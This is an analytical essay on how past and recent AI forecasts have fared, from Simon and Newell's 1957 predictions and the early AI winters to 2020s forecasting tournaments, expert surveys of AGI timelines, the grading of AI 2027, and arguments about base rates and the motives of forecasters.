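In a 1957 talk, published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk.

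| Prediction for 1967 | First good claim to success | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 to 2026, depending on what counts | 29 to 59 years |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s | About 30 years |
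| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | None | – |

Even the chess result is open to dispute. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, objected that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that the machine would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of the real championship. Accepting this objection changes the date only slightly, because ordinary personal computers could match Deep Blue about ten years later. Some people saw at the time that 1967 was too soon. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

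Simon and Newell had some evidence for their prediction about the theorem. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the original, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. But those theorems were already known. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Few mathematicians would rank that proof with the results of autumn 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is important, but one person proposed it and another chose the approach to the proof.

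The music prediction is hard to score because it doesn't specify how many critics must agree. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the results interesting. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for Bach. Psychologists did adopt the idea of the mind as an information processor, but most of their theories are still not computer programs.

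All four predictions missed the deadline. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport about the chess prediction, Simon nonetheless called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). His view is defensible if the aim was to name things computers would eventually do, but the predictions were useless to anyone planning for 1967.

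Forecasters often grade their own predictions generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book, and one review he commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct. Nine volunteers later made 531 judgements of 172 statements from the book, and only 42% of those judgements were "true" or "weakly true".

### What Simon and Minsky said about human-level machines

Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at digging. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for bookkeeping and have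 people dig.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon expected people to remain better suited to rough physical environments, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. But those expectations qualify Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. He still made the very strong claim that machines would be capable of "any work", which was wrong in 1985.

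The quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky is less reliable. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quotes him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Problems elsewhere in the article give reason to believe Minsky. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office. But Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, said the team had never shown Darrach a demonstration, because it was changing computers throughout his visit.

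Minsky was too optimistic even if we set aside the disputed quotation. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by the 1990s. The mathematician I. J. Good also published his guesses. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, but in 1970 he gave a later date for an "ultraintelligent machine", around 1994, give or take ten years.

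Other experts were much more cautious. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Today's neural networks fit that description fairly well. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

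The earliest survey tells a similar story. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 2014. At the end of the period Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype, the typical expert expected to wait about forty years.

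### Two critical reviews and the money that followed

In 1966 a US government committee known as ALPAC reviewed machine translation and found it slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. The committee said nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to a textbook Muehlhauser cites, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

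John Pierce of Bell Labs, who chaired ALPAC, had already argued with the optimists in public. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research in 1973. He approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but thought little of attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. The government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

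Accounts differ on how severe this first "AI winter" was. Some date it from 1973, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 the field's "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and Britain restored its AI funding. Then the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and many companies found their expert systems too expensive to maintain.

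Muehlhauser thinks the excitement during the 1980s AI boom was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, so the boom should not be counted as another failed promise of human-level AI. Senior researchers were also warning against hype, and they introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 meeting, when AI was still attracting a lot of money.

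The ALPAC and Lighthill reviews were right about the methods they assessed but provide little evidence about later ones. Machine translation lost its US government funding in the 1960s but became a free everyday service in the 2000s.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added it might take ten. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists when the ten years ended in autumn 2026. US programmes offered about 1,200 radiology training posts in 2025, a record.

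Hinton was partly right about the technology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and helped find more cancers. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to doctors and patients, and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton's advice on training would have left hospitals short of staff. He said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

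Car companies made more precise promises. The executives Carlos Ghosn and Mark Fields appear in Keenable's unsigned list, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, its sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
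| Carlos Ghosn of Nissan, 2013: Nissan will sell self-driving cars | 2020 | Missed |
| Mark Fields of Ford, 2016: Ford will supply taxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed; Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |

By 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, but only in the cities it had chosen. Brin's prediction came true three years late in one city and much later elsewhere. A car that handles most streets is not ready to sell if it fails on the rest, and the executives seem to have underestimated how long it would take to handle the remaining streets.

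### Experts who expected too little

Experts have also been wrong about what computers could not do. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a job that would be very hard to automate. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down all the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with safety drivers on board. Its engineers did not have to write every rule by hand, because software could learn from data.

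Forecasts about Go went wrong for a similar reason. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took nineteen years. He was right that a computer could not search far enough ahead in Go, but neural networks reduced the need to search so far.

Specialists were also too pessimistic about milestones that were much closer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a top professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When asked how long it would take a program to win without a head start, Coulom guessed ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Go programs had long improved by about one stone a year, and extending that trend would have given 2018, which was much closer. That accuracy would have been partly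 luck, since the last few stones are usually the hardest to gain.

Some critics claimed that computers could never do certain things. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which machines can't have. He also seemed to argue that machines can't learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

Hubert Dreyfus had a much better record. In a 1965 report, he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He lost a game of chess to the program Mac Hack in 1967, but Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus also concluded that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done directly towards making them intelligent.

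In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but that didn't show that a computer could never beat him, and in 1989 he lost all four games to the program Deep Thought.

Expert forecasts from 2016 tended to be too optimistic about physical tasks and too pessimistic about language tasks. In a table of milestones in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which did not happen. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs and answer open-ended factual questions in 2026, but it could do the first in 2021 and the second in 2022.

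Doubting AI can also be a mistake. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew several people who built their careers around the belief that AI would be enormously important. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that he thought this was "a pretty bad bet" and that he was badly wrong. These people are a selected group, since fewer essays are written about people who bet on technologies that failed.

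### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) goes beyond famous examples, using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and using his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

They tested two popular jokes about forecasters. They found little support for the first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it. There was more support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of those they classed as non-expert. The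 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not say who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

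| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though the data are sparse and don't show which group is right. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it and to talk about it in public. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection makes experts' predicted dates decades too early. The database is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

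Testing the joke that AI is always twenty years away would require many forecasts from each decade. Most of the predictions come from the last decade or two before the study, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Someone who said in 2011 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2027 to 2036, so those predictions have not failed. AI Impacts (2015) found only six predictions from before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole set was 30 years. All six would fall below the median by chance only once in 64 times. That suggests unusual early optimism, although the larger 1972 survey does not show it.

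### Do past failures justify doubt today?

The 15 failed predictions of human-level AI in the database all forecast the same event, so they are not 15 independent tests. Nearly all of them failed together when the event had not happened by the turn of the century, and the record would look the same whether it was a few years away or impossible. This weakens the simplest sceptical argument, which is that people have predicted human-level AI many times and have always been wrong, so they are probably wrong again.

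Lists of failed predictions also depend on their rules for inclusion. Keenable reports that of 23 forecasters who missed a deadline, all but one "aimed too soon". But the list includes only claims whose deadlines have passed, which excludes most pessimistic predictions because they tend to have distant deadlines or none. Hut's hundred-year forecast for Go, for example, is left out because its deadline is 2097, even though it was proved wrong in 2016. A longer version of the list has 44 missed predictions, 21 of them made since 2016, but Keenable doesn't count the predictions that came true, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

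Even a complete list would be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study of forecasts in general, found that many were too vague to judge and few stated how confident the forecaster was. Keenable's list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a year he had called the most likely. Even the most likely year may have only a few percent of the probability when a forecast is spread over several decades, so Legg didn't fail in the way Ford did.

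The failed predictions show that an expert's feeling that AI is twenty years away is poor evidence, because experts felt the same way when it was further off. This removes a reason to believe in short timelines but does not give a reason to believe in long ones.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which comes fairly predictably from money and effort, from progress that needs new insight. They warn that a forecast based on computer speed works only if grind is enough. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could schedule, and it arrived fourteen years later. Modern forecasters have decades of measurements connecting compute to performance, which Simon lacked. They still have to assume that the same methods will work on tasks AI can't yet do, and early researchers made a similar assumption when they took chess to be the core of intelligence.

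Training compute has also grown faster since 2010. If it doubled every 20 months until then and every six months afterwards, it doubled about 32 times from 1956 to 2010 and another 32 times by 2026. About half of the doublings since 1956 would therefore have come in the last sixteen years, after almost all the famous failed predictions.

We can use this to work out a rough base rate. If something has failed to happen in n trials, and every underlying success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens in the next m trials is

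m / (n + m + 1)

The answer depends on what we count as a trial. The table assumes that no system has yet reached human level.

| Trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of research | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| One doubling of compute, at the current pace | 64 | 20 | 24% |
| One doubling of compute, slowing to one every two years after 2030 | 64 | 11 | 14% |

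These figures don't account for what current systems can do, and they depend on the starting assumption. In 1957, after one year of research, the same formula would have given an 83% chance of human-level AI within ten years, an even more optimistic forecast than Simon's. After 70 years of research, it doesn't justify confidence either way about whether AGI will arrive within a decade.

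## How recent forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Most old predictions about AI came without probabilities, so we can say whether they failed but not how badly. In recent years, forecasters have given probabilities for results that anyone can check on a fixed date.

### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered professional forecasters prize money for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had expected 12.7% by June 2022 and that the actual score was 50.3%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the best model got 68%. But progress on recognizing images altered to fool a classifier was somewhat slower than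 they expected.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Timing doesn't explain why Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, also underestimated progress. In a forecast Steinhardt bought, Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

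Forecasters did better after that surprise. The June 2023 result of 69.6% was close to the middle of the range Steinhardt himself had predicted. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

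| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so the specialists' real advantage is much smaller. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

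Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their errors about AI therefore don't reflect a general habit of underestimating technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends.

### The newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

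The forecast for 2030 was about five years too late, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and 14% would have been about two. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened by then.

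A bigger surprise came in mathematics when Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem such as one of these, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In October 2026, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

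The panel's 60% forecast was consistent with success in 2026, since that is before 2040. To score it properly, we would need to know what probability the experts gave to the first year or two. Some people had expected success too soon. For example, the AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025.

People who expect fast progress did well on a survey about 2025. It had 421 respondents, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

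| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' largest error was on revenue. Part of it came from the survey's outdated starting figure, as the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even if respondents had started from that figure and assumed threefold growth, the high end of what many of them expected, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

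### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, they checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it tracked had moved, on average, at roughly 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In July they raised that estimate to about 75%.

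At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. The project's own model gives later dates because computing power and research staff grow more slowly in it.

The average combines very different results. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published chart showed, which contained an error.

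The forecasters graded their own predictions. Taking the median of all 15 would have given a more flattering result, 84%, but they averaged by category because seven of the 15 were about compute, which they consider less central to AI progress.

The scenario's milestones for the end of 2026 also look mixed. The scenario predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year. But a central forecast at the scenario's speed puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, which is probably too high, since the best reported horizon this autumn was about one week.

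In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By publication, their rough median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2028. If such an AI arrives in 2028, the scenario will have been too early, but the forecast published with it will have been about right.

### Executives' deadlines

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* scores this and other claims by people in the industry. The last column of the table follows Taylor's verdicts for 2025 and later evidence for 2026.

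| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025: models will work alone for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | True of METR's tasks, at 50% success |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | True, but far too cautious |
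| Anthropic, 2025: AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Still open |

Taylor doesn't consider lines of code a relevant measure. If programmers write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody would have bothered to write, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of their work.

Most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor scored were too optimistic about AI. Taylor warns that people who make bold predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so the list is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI also looks doubtful. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns it into a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

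### People who expected progress to stop

Sceptics have also made claims tied to specific dates. In November 2024 Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models. Gary Marcus, who had warned since 2022 that AI might do so, told Time that it had finally "hit a wall" and that "now it seems like we are stuck". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to a similar post by Marcus that "there is no wall".

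Marcus was wrong about AI as a whole, because scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising quickly. But the reports about pretraining were partly right, since OpenAI's pretraining improved little until 2026.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Time that a lull was weak evidence of a slowdown. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute. When people began to say that AI progress had stalled, GPT-4 was only 19 months old, and no company had enough chips to train a model 100 times larger.

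In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor said it was premature to declare scaling dead, since nobody outside the companies knew which ideas had been tried. They also argued that industry leaders' sudden change of mind showed how little their forecasts were worth. They expected longer reasoning to bring rapid short-term gains that were uneven across different kinds of work, which was a good description of the next two years.

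They were less clearly right that capability improvements are only extremely weakly connected to economic effects. The flat share of firms reporting an effect on profits fits that view, but the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue does not.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 3.6 hours, compared with two hours for o3 less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling time of between four and five months, shorter than in METR's long-run trend. The release still disappointed many people and revived talk of a plateau. Disappointment was reasonable for people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the model was on trend.

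In 2025, some forecasters moved their dates later. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said many had done so because they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Kokotajlo then moved his date for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

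Marcus did better with a specific prediction that, by the end of 2025, no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judges that he was right. But AI could be improving quickly and still fail all those tasks, so this doesn't support his claim that progress was stuck.

### Why surveys give such different dates for AGI

A change of wording produced one of the largest gaps between forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that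 respondents thought about whole jobs differently, perhaps because they pictured employers replacing people.

Survey results also depend on who answers. The survey about 2025 used almost the same definition as AI Impacts' question about tasks, but its median was 2030 instead of 2047. Its organizers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and most respondents were early in their careers. The survey also took place about a year later, but that probably explains little of the 17-year difference.

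The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used a strict definition of AGI. Under it, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

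People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. If the condition has an 80% chance of being met, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) for the overall chance to reach 50%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

In an earlier question to the same panel, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and corrected its report after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) and other posts criticized this. The expected shares can differ a lot from the probabilities. For example, someone certain of moderate progress might still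 expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *A major flaw* also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so respondents had no way to choose a really slow future.

Here are the dates from four sources:

| Source | Milestone | Median date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Was 2060 a year earlier |
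| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 | Was 2164 a year earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | First asked in 2026 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Earlier than several years ago |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code | Mid-2028 | Was late 2029 |

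In August the AI Futures Project said its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. Between 2025 and 2026, the Institute's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their timelines in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. The groups read the same news and each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups would be.

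We can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Forecasters who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree completely about what those scores mean for ordinary work.

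### How assumptions determine a forecast

Six years before she extrapolated from Anthropic's acceleration, Ajeya Cotra made a forecast based on compute. It gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI", with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052. *Biological Anchors* explains the steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and raise it to 10¹⁶ because AI designs may be less efficient.
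2. Estimate the compute needed to train a neural network that runs at that rate.
3. Allow for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets.
4. Find the year when a developer could afford the training.

The second step depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra considered delays of a few minutes, a few hours and a few years, and each increase multiplied the compute by 1,000.

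To estimate the effect on the date, we start from Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025. If efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year after 2020, the same result would have needed about 9 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods. The last two columns assume that compute and efficiency together grow twelvefold a year from that point, as in Ord's figures, or only threefold.

| Delay before feedback | Compute needed, with 2020 methods | Year reached at 12× | Year reached at 3× |
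|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10³⁰ | 2026 | 2027 |
| Hours | 10³³ | 2029 | 2034 |
| Years | 10³⁶ | 2032 | 2040 |

These dates are earlier than Cotra's median largely because they are based on faster assumed growth in compute and efficiency. The same method can give any year from 2026 to 2040, depending on two assumptions that nobody can check directly. If the fast trend has held, developers have already reached the lowest requirement without producing a second Industrial Revolution, which is some evidence that the requirement was too low.

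Cotra also considered how much computation a person's brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much in training and still did not match an educated adult, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

### Does a motive to exaggerate matter?

Sceptics often point out that AI companies profit from predictions of rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist as saying that companies may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Amodei told an interviewer in 2024 that Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it could not produce better models.

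People who predict a slowdown can have motives too. A critic who has warned for years that progress would stall has a reputation to protect. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money for it. By late 2024 he was saying that gains from bigger models had levelled off, and his new company had far less money for chips than its rivals. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this may explain his change of mind.

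A prediction can be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it, but the motive makes it weaker evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Suppose also that an executive would have a 95% chance of predicting this if AGI were going to arrive by then, and a 90% chance if it weren't. Hearing the prediction should raise our estimate only to about 21%, but the executive's motive is no reason to go below 20%. The same calculation applies to a sceptic who would predict a slowdown whatever the evidence.

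Claims are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests or when outsiders can check them. Sutskever's interest in a plateau didn't make him wrong about pretraining, and OpenAI's perplexity figures later gave his view some support. Independent groups checked the Riemann proof, so Anthropic's interest in rapid progress has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't. Narayanan and colleagues put this advantage at a few months at most, which matters little for a three-year forecast but can matter a great deal for a one-year forecast. One participant in the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before OpenAI published it.
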